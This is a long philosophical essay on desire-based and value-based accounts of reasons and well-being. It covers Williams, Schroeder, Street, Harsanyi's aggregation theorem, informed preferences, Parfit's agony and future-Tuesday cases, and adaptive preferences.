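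Schroeder hopes to avoid all three conclusions. In his example, Katie needs help, and this is a reason for anyone to help her, no matter what they want. He argues that helping Katie will promote at least one of a person's desires, whatever those desires are, so the person would still have the reason if they lost any one of them. He doesn't claim that everyone shares a particular desire, such as a concern for other people.

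Schroeder's argument depends on a very loose idea of what it takes to promote a desire. If you want to get home on time, he says, you have a reason to do anything that has *some* chance of getting you there. If Mary wants new shoes, she has a reason to avoid any false belief, because one error can lead to others and leave her without the shoes. So people with nothing else in common could all have reason to believe what is true.

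Schroeder rejects the usual Humean assumption that a reason is as weighty as the desire behind it is strong, which would make most people's reasons to help Katie feeble. He thinks a weak desire that an action barely promotes can still support a weighty reason. His theory also faces the opposite problem, that it gives people reasons to do all sorts of silly things. He accepts that they have these reasons but says the reasons weigh very little.

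McPherson objects that if promoting a desire is this easy, everything will be a reason to do everything. Suppose he is looking for his keys, which are in the kitchen. If he wrongly thinks that Amy has them and that she is in the kitchen, he will go there and find the keys. So false beliefs can promote desires just as true ones can. Even trying to drive off a cliff has a tiny chance of getting you home on time. McPherson also suspects that if Katie's need explains why helping her would promote some of your desires, it will also explain why *harming* her would.

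Schroeder could answer that the reasons to harm Katie exist but weigh almost nothing. But he explains the weight of reasons by appealing to reasons that everyone has. If the theory also gives everyone reasons to care about the wrong things, he can't use weight to dismiss them without assuming what he needs to show. Schroeder suggests he could settle for reasons shared by all human beings, or by all the people around here. McPherson thinks the first is hardly easier to establish, and that if Humeans retreat to the second, they might as well say reasons are relative to each person. McPherson's objection seems to succeed against the theory as Schroeder states it, and it doesn't affect Williams's more modest position. However, any Humean who follows Williams has to accept that a callous enough person may have no reason to help Katie.

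This is a serious drawback, because people so readily judge otherwise. McPherson points out that it can strike me that *you* have a reason to help Katie just as directly as it strikes me that I do, and I don't first consider anyone's desires in either case. Such judgments may be wrong, but a Humean who rejects them needs to explain why they come so easily.

### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street, another American philosopher, starts from what people value instead of what they desire. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) describes constructivism as the view that a claim about reasons is true if it follows from within the practical point of view, the standpoint of anyone who takes some things to be good or bad, required or optional. Many philosophers instead describe it as the view that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure would produce, such as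 a fair agreement among people who don't know their own place in society, but Street finds this description inadequate.

Suppose Tom has always believed that people with children should look after their own health. He has a young daughter but has never applied this principle to himself, and he feels no desire for the treatment. His values and the facts of his life still give him a reason to accept it. He can therefore be wrong about his reasons, and he could recognise the mistake by his own standards.

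Korsgaard also thinks that reasons come from the standpoint of people who value things, but she holds that anyone who values anything is committed to certain moral principles. Street thinks that valuing something does not by itself commit a person to any particular moral conclusion, and that people's reasons depend on what they happen to value. She therefore has to accept that someone with coherent but terrible values could have reason to act on them.

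Schwartz and Velasco ask whose point of view Street has in mind. Their example is the claim that Ann has reason to buy a calculator, which they argue follows neither from Ann's own practical point of view nor from that of valuers in general. The second point is easy to accept, since a person can value things without caring about anything a calculator would help with. Street's best answer is Ann's own values together with the relevant facts, such as that she wants to pass an exam and is bad at long division.

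A value-based philosopher will say that this gets Tom's own thinking wrong. Tom believes he has a reason to look after his daughter because she needs him. If he imagines no longer valuing her welfare, he thinks he would still have that reason but fail to see it. Street can explain this belief as Tom judging his future self by his present values. But she thinks a person's reasons depend on that person's own standpoint, so she has to say that Tom is mistaken and that his future self might have no such reason. Her critics have to explain how the child's needs could count in favour of anything if nobody had ever valued anything. Street also argues that evolution makes it hard to believe in values that don't depend on what anyone values.

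### Why Tom's other wants matter

For Williams and Street, the trustee's reasons depend on what he himself cares about, so Tom's wishes don't automatically give him any reason to act. In practice, a trustee nearly always has some suitable motive. He may be fond of Tom, take pride in keeping his word or fear a lawsuit. If he cared about none of these, Williams could call him dishonest but not irrational. Schroeder would still say that the trustee has a reason to help Tom, if Schroeder's account of shared reasons can be made to work.

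A trustee who wants to help Tom do what he has most reason to do must look beyond the instruction to buy stamps. If Tom asked for them because he wrongly thought his illness was incurable, his request rests on a false belief, like the man's wish to drink what is in the bottle. Even if he has the facts right, he may want other things that the treatment would help him get, such as a trip to a stamp fair in the spring or the chance to see his daughter through school. He almost certainly wants the pain to stop. Each of these desires gives him a reason to have the treatment, and he might choose it over the stamps once he considered them together. If he still cared more about the stamps, Williams would have no ground for saying that he had most reason to be treated.

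Williams discusses a patient who needs medicine but consistently and persuasively denies any interest in his health. Williams suggests that when we say the patient has a reason to take it, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well. He accepts that the patient has no reason to take the medicine if he really has no such wish, has no false beliefs and could not come to want it by deliberating from anything else he cares about. But Williams warns that these are strong assumptions, and that we will seldom think we know them to be true.

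## The case that a person's good is what they prefer

If Williams's patient does not care at all about his health, he may have no reason to take his medicine, but the medicine could still be good for him. A philosopher who denies that it could be good for him has to make the separate claim that how well a person's life goes depends on what that person prefers.

A preference utilitarian can accept that a person's good is what they prefer without thinking that all reasons come from the agent's own wants. Someone can also trace reasons to wants without thinking that well-being depends on wants. Daniel Pallies, in *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (*Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy*, 2025), mentions someone who visits a depressed friend out of duty. A Humean can say that she has a reason to go because she wants to do her duty. But getting what she wants doesn't seem to make her own life go better.

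### Preference autonomy

The economist John Harsanyi defends a principle he calls *preference autonomy*, which holds that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He states it in an essay in Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). De Vita, who would prefer a less subjective standard, writes in *Individual preferences and social justice* that the principle has been immensely influential in welfare economics, the study of how policies affect people's well-being.

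Part of the view's appeal is the thought that a person's good shouldn't be alien to them. If a hermit has tried company, understands what other people get from it and still sees nothing in it for him, it is hard to believe that friends would make his life better. The American philosopher Peter Railton argues that what is good for a person must be something he would find attractive to some degree, at least if he were rational and aware of the facts. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, imagines a species of solitary creatures who neither want nor enjoy company. He thinks friendship would have no value for them in itself, even if they understood that a friend might be useful in an emergency.

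T. M. Scanlon reverses the explanation. He thinks people want friends because they understand that friendship is good for them. Harsanyi replies that they learn this from experience, by finding that friends meet their needs and desires. But that may explain only how people find out that friendship is good for them. A hiker learns from her thirst that she needs water, though the thirst isn't what makes water good for her. The solitary creatures are better evidence for Harsanyi, since they aren't ignorant of anything. But they lack both the desire for company and the ability to enjoy it, so the example doesn't show which matters.

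Someone could also accept that nothing is good for a person who doesn't care about it, yet deny that a thing is better for her the more she wants it. Sen and Williams distinguish these two claims when they discuss moral importance, and the distinction applies to well-being too. Raz accepts only the first, since he thinks goals must be both worthwhile and a person's own. Sen and Williams note that such views have the awkward consequence that a thing may be very valuable as long as someone has the faintest desire for it, then suddenly become worthless when the desire disappears.

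Another reason economists rely on preferences is that choices reveal them. If commuters pay extra for a faster train, an economist can see roughly how much the time matters to them. Nobody has a similar way to measure whether poetry is worth more than friendship, and Harsanyi complains that we can't tell from Scanlon's list of goods which of two people has the better share.

Choices can mislead us about preferences, however. Harsanyi describes Jack, a heavy smoker who has decided to stop and is seeking medical help but still lights up whenever he feels the urge. Harsanyi says Jack prefers to give up smoking, despite what he does. And if preferences are useful because we can observe them, their usefulness supports only Hausman's view that they are evidence of people's good.

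Harsanyi also thinks preference autonomy protects people from those who claim to know better. In his example, Peter could become a good mathematician or a good historian, and chooses history. An observer might rightly say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of finding a job. But if the observer says that mathematics is intrinsically nobler, and Peter doesn't want to choose on that basis, Harsanyi sees no argument that could show Peter is wrong.

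This account protects Peter from other people's ideals, but it doesn't always protect his choices. An alcoholic who would prefer to be sober if he thought clearly may be better off if someone locks up the whisky. Harsanyi says that a friend may refuse to buy him another drink but has no right to stop him by force. That claim is about authority, and it doesn't follow from Harsanyi's account of what is good for the man.

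### Harsanyi's theorem

If a person's good depends on their preferences, we still need a way to judge outcomes that are good for some people and bad for others. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi argued that we should add people's utilities together.

A person's utilities are numbers that represent their preferences. Harsanyi derives these numbers from how people rank gambles, using a method due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose Ann wants to exhibit her stamps at her club's annual show, and would most like the main room, then the side room, and least like to be left out. If she is indifferent between having the side room for certain and a gamble that gives her a one-in-three chance of the main room and otherwise leaves her out, we can score the three outcomes 6, 2 and 0, because a third of 6 is 2.

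For a fixed group of people, the theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. These require, among other things, that preferences be complete and consistent, and they imply that the person ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. The moral ranking of outcomes and gambles satisfies the same axioms.
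3. If at least one person prefers *X* to *Y* and nobody prefers *Y* to *X*, then *X* is morally better. If everyone is indifferent between them, they are equally good.

It follows that social welfare, *W*, is a weighted sum of the utilities of the *n* people in the group:

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ, where every weight *a* is greater than zero.

The 1955 version needed only the indifference part of the third condition, as Weymark explains in the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*. Harsanyi noted that he needed another condition to rule out negative weights, which would make some people's gains count against an outcome.

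To see why the formula has to be a sum, suppose one outcome gives Ann a utility of 6 and Ben 2, while another gives Ann 2 and Ben 6. A coin toss between the two outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 4. If we measured social welfare by multiplying utilities, both outcomes would score 12, so by the second condition the coin toss should also score 12. But an outcome that gave both of them 4 for certain would score 16, even though Ann and Ben are both indifferent between that outcome and the toss. A weighted sum avoids this conflict.

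Some critics reject the second condition. If two patients need the last dose of a drug equally badly, tossing a coin seems fairer than just handing it to one of them. Yet if it would be equally good for either patient to get the dose, the second condition implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking one. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves lists doubts about applying these axioms to the moral ranking among the main objections to Harsanyi's argument.

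### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose the stamp club has to choose between two plans. Plan A gives Ann the main room and Ben the side room, and Plan B swaps them. Carl, a third member, isn't exhibiting. Their utilities are as follows:

| | Ann | Ben | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| **Plan B** | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |

If everyone has equal weight, Plan B wins by 11 to 9. But the three conditions don't require equal weights. Harsanyi gets them by adding a fourth condition, that the formula must treat all individuals alike.

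We must also be able to compare one person's utilities with another's. We could double all of Ann's numbers without misrepresenting her preferences, since she would still rank every gamble the same way. Plan A would then win 15 to 13. We can't tell from the three members' separate rankings which set of numbers to use.

Harsanyi thinks we make such comparisons all the time. A family with one nut left at the end of a long walk has to decide who needs it most. We do this by imagining ourselves in another person's position, with their tastes and upbringing. We assume that, once we have allowed for these differences, other people react much as we do. Harsanyi calls this assumption the *similarity postulate*. He admits that nobody can test it directly, but argues that we need the same assumption to believe that other people have feelings at all. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the comparisons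 are meaningless, but it gives less support to comparisons in precise numbers. A preference theorist who wants to add up people's good must also rely on something besides their preferences.

Another proposal, from John Broome, is that amounts of individual good get their meaning from judgments about which outcomes are better overall. The philosopher Jake Nebel rejects it and prefers the view that there is some independent way to compare people's good. Broome's proposal would let us choose the weights, but we could no longer use the sum to find out which plan is better, since we would have to know that already.

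Harsanyi has a different argument that gives each person equal weight from the start. He asks which plan someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being Ann, Ben or Carl, with that person's tastes. Her expected utility would be 3 under Plan A and 3⅔ under Plan B, so she would choose Plan B. The equal chance makes her choice impartial, but she has to compare Ann's disappointment with Ben's pleasure before she can calculate the expected utilities.

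Sen raised a different objection, which Weymark later developed, that people's rankings of gambles may not measure how well off they are. Ann might refuse to give up the side room unless she was almost certain to get the main room, either because the main room would add little to her life or because she hates taking risks. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recall that economists first acclaimed Harsanyi's theorems as pathbreaking for social ethics, and that Sen then criticised them as hardly relevant to it.

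Harsanyi replies that willingness to take risks usually reflects how much a thing matters to someone. A man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 may badly need the money for a deposit on a car. Greaves instead defends Harsanyi by arguing that before von Neumann and Morgenstern, talk of "well-being" did not refer to one exact scale, so he was making a vague idea precise rather than confusing two clear ones. If she is right, the objection is less damaging than it looks. But a precise scale still needs some connection with what people care about, and critics can fairly ask whether someone's dislike of gambling should affect how much her gains count.

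### Whether spite should count

Carl does not care where anyone's stamps hang. He prefers Plan B because he dislikes Ann and would enjoy seeing her lose the main room, and that accounts for all of his 4. If we leave out his spite, Plan A wins by 9 to 7.

Harsanyi would leave out Carl's wish to hurt Ann. In the essay on preference autonomy, he excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social welfare, even when they would survive full information and careful thought. He argues that our moral duties to others rest on goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards Carl can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Ann. Harsanyi still counts Carl as a member of the moral community, but excludes the part of his personality that wishes Ann harm.

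Sympathy alone does not obviously support this. Someone who sympathised with both Carl and Ann might weigh his satisfaction against her disappointment. J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, thought that preferences like Carl's should count. To exclude Carl's satisfaction entirely, Harsanyi has to rely on a judgment that malice deserves no help. He concedes in a note that he lacks a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate, and says that such a theory would be a major step forward.

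In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi excludes all external preferences from social welfare, meaning preferences about other people's lives rather than one's own. Applying this rule doesn't require anyone to decide which preferences are nasty. The rule can also be defended as fair. If Carl's 4 came from affection for Ben, counting it would give Ben's interests extra weight just because he has a friend in the club, and would put a lonely exhibitor at a disadvantage. However, the rule treats Carl's affection the same as his spite, and Plan A would win by 9 to 7 in either case. Many people will think that a wish to see a friend do well has a better claim to count than a wish to see a rival humiliated.

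Harsanyi can't use the theorem to justify excluding spite. If the club could print Ann's name in smaller type on the poster, and Ann and Ben didn't mind either way but Carl would love it, then the third condition implies that the smaller type is morally better. To avoid this result, Harsanyi has to remove Carl's spite before he applies the condition, and he needs a reason other than the theorem for removing it.

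So a preference theorist can exclude spite without a standard of what is worth wanting, but he needs a moral standard that is independent of people's preferences. He can still hold a preference-based view of well-being, on which Ann's humiliation would be good for Carl, and add that nobody has a duty to provide it. But he has to give up the idea that morality consists only in adding together whatever is good for each person. How strongly Carl wants something is then a separate matter from what he can claim from others.

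### From actual to informed preferences

Few philosophers think that satisfying every preference is good for a person, and Harsanyi counts only informed preferences. If Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that won't help, a medicine that would cure him is still better for him. In a 1955 note, Harsanyi had already suggested that critics of his theorem might count informed preferences instead of actual ones. He also mentioned counting the preferences that people *ought* to have by some ethical standard, but he thought this would remove most of the individualism from his conditions.

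Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, proposed a more definite test, which he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. As Harsanyi describes it, a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the consequences of satisfying a desire and of not satisfying it, and the desire is rational if it survives. Harsanyi objects that a drug addict's craving might survive even though the addict is convinced that he would be much better off without it. Harsanyi would follow the addict's considered judgment instead. But if the addict is judging what would be good for him, there must already be something for him to get right. Harsanyi could reply that the addict is working out which life would best satisfy his deeper preferences.

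Informed preferences also need careful wording. James Griffin describes a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. It would be silly to serve him caviar tonight because a better-informed version of him would enjoy it. Harsanyi answers that the man's informed preference is for caviar *with* a trained palate. Railton's more general solution is to ask what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual self to want. For example, a fully informed Tom would not need a stamp catalogue, since he would already know everything in it, but he might well want the actual Tom to have one.

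In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether this fully informed adviser would be any authority on the actual person's life. To compare a life of collecting with life in a monastery, the adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one, which a description may not convey. If he tried one after the other, the first might change how he experienced the second. Someone who remembers years of giving up possessions can't take the simple delight in a rare stamp that Tom does.

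After experiencing every life open to Tom, the adviser might have become a very different person. Sobel suggests that he might see Tom's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and think Tom better off dead. Rosati argues that giving a person more information doesn't guarantee that he will become someone whose advice his original self has reason to accept. The adviser might know everything about Tom's life but no longer care about anything in it.

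One remedy is to give the adviser less information. Harsanyi says that in practice we can judge another person's informed preferences only by the best information we have, and Tom can learn his prognosis without changing so much that he would not recognize himself. But the theorist then has to say which facts are relevant. If they include everything that would change Tom's mind, the theorist has returned to the original adviser. If they are the facts that bear on what is good for Tom, the theorist is relying on the idea of a person's good to explain that same idea.

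Harsanyi has a similar difficulty with what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again. He says these aren't the person's real preferences, but admits that it can be hard to tell a compulsion from a strange but genuine taste. He suggests that the more pointless the behaviour looks, the more likely it is to be a disturbance. This may be sensible medical advice, but it lets the observer's view of what is pointless affect whose preferences count.

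These problems raise the more basic question of why the informed Tom's preferences should matter more than the actual Tom's. If they matter more because the informed Tom knows better what is good for Tom, they are evidence of Tom's good rather than its source. If they matter because they are Tom's own, the actual Tom's preferences seem to have a better claim. A preference theorist can reply that the actual Tom wants to avoid mistakes. This reply works well when he has the wrong facts about a medicine, but less well when the informed Tom has come to care about different things.

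### Wanting something and taking pleasure in it

Pallies thinks preference theorists have picked the wrong attitude. He imagines three violinists at a party who never find out whether the guests are listening. Newbie expects the guests to ignore her and would be thrilled to have their attention. Diva takes their attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. Paycheck doesn't care. Newbie and Diva both prefer an attentive audience. But Pallies judges that attention would be very good for Newbie and make little difference to Diva, while being ignored would be very bad for Diva and make little difference to Newbie.

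If that is right, a ranking of outcomes leaves out something important about well-being, and so do Harsanyi's utilities. They can represent how much more Newbie wants attention than inattention, but their zero point is arbitrary, so they can't show whether she stands to gain something good or to avoid something bad.

Pallies proposes that our attitudes make a thing good for us when we are disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for us when we are disposed to take displeasure in it, a view he calls *hedonic subjectivism*. Unlike in hedonism, the thing itself is good for us, and not only the pleasure. If the fundraiser whose hospital was never built took great pleasure in the thought of it, her life lacked a good that it would have had if the hospital had been built. Pallies leaves open whether some things, such as knowledge, are also good for people whatever their attitudes.

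To show that valuing something isn't enough to make it good for a person, Pallies describes Eva, who walks to work through a park because her parents always told her it was better than walking through the city. She values the walks and believes they are good for her, but she takes no pleasure in them. If she gradually stopped valuing them, she wouldn't seem to lose anything. This is persuasive, though Eva adopted her parents' opinion without thinking about it, and a defender of preference autonomy could say that this is why her valuing the walks matters so little.

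David Chalmers offers a harder case: "Vulcans", conscious beings who feel no pleasure or displeasure but still want to advance science and help those around them. On Pallies's view, a Vulcan's attitudes can't make success in these aims good for her. Pallies replies that a being can plan and act without caring about anything, and asks what a Vulcan's caring could consist in if she has no such feelings. But he is relying on the intuition that caring requires feeling, which Chalmers's example calls into question. If a Vulcan spent thirty years looking for a cure and thought that nothing mattered more, many people would say that finding it made her life go better. Harsanyi would have to agree if this was what she preferred on reflection.

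## Whether a person can want the wrong things

The Vulcan wants something that most people think is worth having. If she wanted only to arrange pebbles in rows, or to make other people miserable, it would be much harder to accept that her preferences determine what is good for her or what she has reason to do.

Everyone agrees that people can want the wrong thing by mistake, like the man in Williams's example who wants to drink what turns out to be petrol. They disagree about people who have made no such mistake. A preference-based account, whether it counts actual or informed preferences, has to go by what these people want. On a value-based account, they could still want something they have no reason to want or that would do them no good.

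### Indifference to future agony

Parfit imagines knowing that some event will one day cause him agony. He has thought about it as well as anyone could, and he still has no desire to avoid it. Nor would avoiding it get him anything else he wants. In *On What Matters* (2011) he uses this case against every theory on which a person's reasons all depend on their present desires, actual or informed. The argument goes roughly as follows:

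1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. Someone could know what the agony would be like and think clearly about it, yet have no present desire that avoiding it would serve.
3. If all reasons depended on present desires, this person would have no reason to avoid the agony.
4. So not all reasons depend on present desires.

Parfit thinks our reason to avoid future agony comes from what the agony will be like. He calls such reasons *object-given* because they come from facts about the thing we want or want to avoid. He is inclined to think that calling the agony bad is only a short way of saying that it has features that give us a reason to avoid it, so its badness isn't a second reason.

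Someone might reject the second premise because a sensation isn't agony unless the person wants it to stop. Parfit answers that the man will want it to stop once it starts, but doesn't care about it now. Someone else might define "what he has most reason to do" as what would best fulfil his informed desires. Kirchin (2017) explains in *Reading Parfit* that Parfit calls this version of the theory a tautology in disguise.

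David Sobel, who raised doubts about fully informed advisers, gives a better reply in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011), which responds to a draft of Parfit's book. He accepts the first premise, noting that it is more widely accepted than the claim that everyone has a reason to be moral. But he denies that a philosopher who bases reasons on desires must count only present desires. He proposes a *Reasons Transfer Principle*: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about that you get it. The man will have a reason to escape the agony when it comes, because he will hate it, so he has a reason to prevent it now. The principle doesn't determine what he should care about in the first place, and it would give him no reason to avoid a sensation he was never going to mind.

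Parfit's own account of pain supports Sobel here. Parfit thinks that a sensation is bad to have only if we dislike it, and that we have no reason to dislike the sensations we dislike. The reason to avoid agony therefore depends on a dislike that is not a response to any reason. Parfit denies that dislikes are desires, because we can dislike only what we are feeling now but can want future things. Sobel replies that a dislike is still an attitude against something, and that the dispute was always about whether attitudes for and against things are the ultimate source of our reasons.

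Sobel admits that his principle needs more work where a person's present values oppose their future ones. Suppose a kind man knows that a brain disease will make him want to torture people next year. If future desires give people reasons now, he seems to have a reason to buy torture equipment now. A philosopher who bases reasons on value can avoid this result by saying that the man's future agony would be bad, but his future desire to torture will not be worth satisfying.

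The agony argument is strong against theories that base a person's reasons only on what they want now or would want now on reflection. It doesn't refute the view that all a person's reasons come from what they want at some time in their life. It also doesn't refute preference-based accounts of well-being, since their defenders can say that the agony will be bad for the man because he will desperately want it to end.

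### Pain on a future Tuesday

In *The Best Objection to the Self-Interest Theory*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a man who never cares about his pains and pleasures on a future Tuesday. During each Tuesday, he cares about them as anyone would. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday, even though he knows that the operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar.

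People can have good reasons to choose the worse of two pains, such as to do penance or to make themselves tougher, but this man has none. Parfit offers a more familiar example for readers who find him too bizarre to discuss. Many people care less about pains that are further off. Suppose another man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He will choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. It is hard to see why a line at twelve months should matter so much.

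Someone who bases reasons on preferences can try to criticise these men without saying what is worth wanting. Michael Smith argues, as Sobel reports, that preferences like theirs are less coherent than other people's because they draw arbitrary distinctions. Parfit replies that most of us also distinguish between more and less painful ordeals, and nobody calls that arbitrary. To explain the difference, we have to say that an ordeal's painfulness is a reason to care about it and its date isn't. This seems a good reply to Smith, but Sobel's principle doesn't depend on calling the date arbitrary. The man will hate the operation when it happens, and that gives him a reason now to avoid it.

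Street takes a bolder position and defends the man, arguing that he seems irrational only because we imagine somebody unlike the person described. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply on a philosophy blog, reports that she considers two versions of him. In the first, his concerns change at midnight. He arranges the operation on Monday, then regrets it on Tuesday and tries to get out of it, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. In the second, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. Street suggests that he would then be calm during the pain, like a monk walking on hot coals, and wouldn't really suffer, so choosing a Tuesday operation would seem less foolish.

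The blog post objects that the calm man may not care about Tuesdays. If he were in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. He may simply prefer to have pain when it doesn't make him suffer. To find out, we could offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine would make Tuesday's pain feel exactly as it would on any other day, if necessary by convincing him that it was another day. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as before.

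Street is right that people's reactions to such cases are poor evidence if they haven't imagined the case as described. But Parfit's man suffers on Tuesdays like anyone else, unlike her calm man. Her other version is much closer to Parfit's, but all she can say about it is that Monday's man treats Tuesday's man as a stranger, which might make him callous but not irrational. Parfit's man can't easily use this excuse, because he agrees that it will be just as much him who is in agony. Street can still insist that his reasons depend on what he values, not on what he believes about his identity. That is consistent with her theory, but it gives someone who doubts the theory because of this case no further reason to accept it.

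### Radios, parsley and Caligula

The American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined the man who turns on every radio he passes. Quinn used him to challenge the idea that a mere disposition to do something can give a person a reason to do it. The man isn't wrong about any fact, so more information won't change his disposition. If that disposition counts as a preference, both actual-preference and informed-preference accounts imply that he has a reason to turn on radios. A value-based philosopher can say that he has none, unless leaving them off distresses him. Parfit makes a similar point about claustrophobia. Someone who knows that a small room is safe may be irrational to want to leave it, but his intense dislike of being there gives him a reason to go.

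Philosophers who base reasons on preferences can answer that being disposed to do something isn't enough for preferring it. Parfit discusses a case of Nagel's in which someone wants there to be parsley on the moon simply because he likes the idea. Parfit calls this "an excellent whim", and adds that wanting parsley in the sea would be a poor one. If Quinn's man liked the idea of every radio in town playing at once, he might well have a slight reason to turn one on. Those who base reasons on preferences will say he has this reason because he likes the idea, while their opponents will say he has it because there is something funny or appealing about the idea. Quinn's case therefore counts against treating a preference as a mere disposition to act, but not against the view that a person's likings give them reasons.

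Cruel desires are harder to accommodate. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who has no false beliefs and whose only aim is to make others suffer. Actual-preference and informed-preference accounts of reasons both imply that he has reason to torture people. Most value-based accounts imply that he has strong reason not to, because of what torture does to its victims.

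A reader commenting on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) says that part of Street's answer is to separate moral reasons from what someone has reason to do overall. If so, Caligula could be doing what he has most reason to do even when it is monstrous by moral standards. The reader notes the odd result that moral truths might then hold whatever anyone's attitudes were, while truths about reasons would depend on them.

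This answer lets us condemn Caligula and stop him, but it doesn't let us say, as many people are sure we can, that he is missing something when he thinks his victims' screams count in favour of going on. Street could again warn that we are picturing a cruel human being who might feel some pity if he let himself, and that someone with no sympathy would be more like an alien that hunts people for sport. But the alien would cause just as much agony, and the agony itself seems to give it a reason to stop. An egoist can accept everything Parfit says about a person's *own* future agony and still deny that Caligula has a reason to care about anyone else's. Answering the egoist requires Nagel's argument that pain matters to everyone.

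### People who have learned to want little

Real people can also want too little for themselves. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes *adaptive preferences*, which people unknowingly adjust to what they can get. He distinguishes them from the wants of someone who deliberately learns to desire less, as a Stoic might.

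Amartya Sen thinks preferences and reported happiness are both poor measures of how well people are doing, because people adjust to hardship. Someone who has been poor all her life may take pleasure in small things and stop wishing for what seems out of reach. He cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows, though there was little reason to think the widows were healthier. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in a dry region of southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. They didn't think of their situation as unhealthy or feel angry about it before a government programme encouraged them to question it.

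If these women's good consisted in getting what they actually wanted, better food and water would have done little for them until they started to want them, which is very hard to believe. An informed-preference account does much better, because the women had no other life to compare theirs with and wanted more once they learned what they lacked.

The account has more trouble with a woman who understands what hunger is doing to her body and still wants little. She grew up believing that a wife should eat last, and reflection doesn't change her mind. It seems bad for her to be malnourished, whatever she thinks about it. A preference theorist might exclude her preference because of how she acquired it. But people also adapt to their limits in ways that serve them well. A runner who damages her knee may lose interest in races and come to love chess, and it would be absurd to ignore her love of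 chess just because an injury led her to it.

A preference theorist could ask whether each woman would keep her preference if she knew how she had come to have it. The runner probably would. The hungry wife might change her mind, and then the theory gives the right answer. But she might instead say that she is grateful to her mother for teaching her how a wife should behave. To say that she is worse off than the runner, a preference theorist then seems to have to assume that food is good for her and that she has learned not to want something good. The later Singer, as a hedonist, also has some trouble here. He can point to the pain and illness that hunger causes, but he has less to say about the loss of education if she is happy without it.

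### What information would change

People who want the wrong things, or fail to want the right ones, would often change their minds if they understood those things better. Sidgwick observed that future pain is often "foreseen but not fore felt", and Sobel thinks that most real cases of indifference to future pain would end if people had an accurate impression of what it will be like. If Tom is indifferent to next year's pain, the trustee might introduce him to someone in a later stage of the illness. Tom may then want the treatment after all, and informed-preference and value-based accounts will agree about what is good for him.

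The two sides disagree only about people whose wants would survive any amount of information and clear thinking. In *The Best Objection to the Self-Interest Theory*, Parfit considers two ways to deny that there are such people. A philosopher could define "thinking clearly" so that nobody who prefers agony on Tuesday counts as thinking clearly. But then he must decide which desires are irrational before he can apply his definition, which concedes Parfit's point. Or he could predict that nobody who thought clearly would have such desires. Parfit says this is hard to know, and that even if it is true, a complete theory should still cover whether the desires would be irrational.

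The table summarises what each account implies about the person's reasons in the first four cases and about the person's good in the last two.

| | Actual preferences | Informed preferences | Value-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent to future agony** | No reason to avoid it, unless later wants count | The same, if his indifference is informed | Reason to avoid it |
| **Indifferent to future Tuesdays** | Reason to choose agony on Tuesday, unless later wants count | The same, if his indifference is informed | Reason to choose the milder pain |
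| **Radio man** | Reason to turn on radios, if a disposition is a preference | The same | No reason, unless it relieves distress |
| **Coherent Caligula** | Reason to torture | The same | On most versions, strong reason not to |
| **People who want little** | They lack little that is good for them | They lack whatever they would want if informed | Hunger and illness are bad for them regardless |
| **Counter of grass** | Counting is good for him | The same, if his want is informed | Some say his pleasure is good but the counting adds nothing |

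Preference theorists could accept all the strange results in the middle column and reply that the people who produce them are nearly all imaginary. That is a fair answer for most practical purposes, but it is less satisfactory as an explanation. If every informed person would want to avoid agony, presumably something about agony makes them want to. Sobel would say that they want to avoid it because they know they will hate it. A value-based philosopher therefore needs cases without this future dislike, such as that of the person who counts blades of grass.

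### The contented counter of grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls describes an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. He supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls thinks that a person's good depends, roughly, on the plan of life he would choose with full information and careful thought. We might suspect that the man counts grass to avoid other people, but if it is his nature to enjoy this and nothing else, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him.

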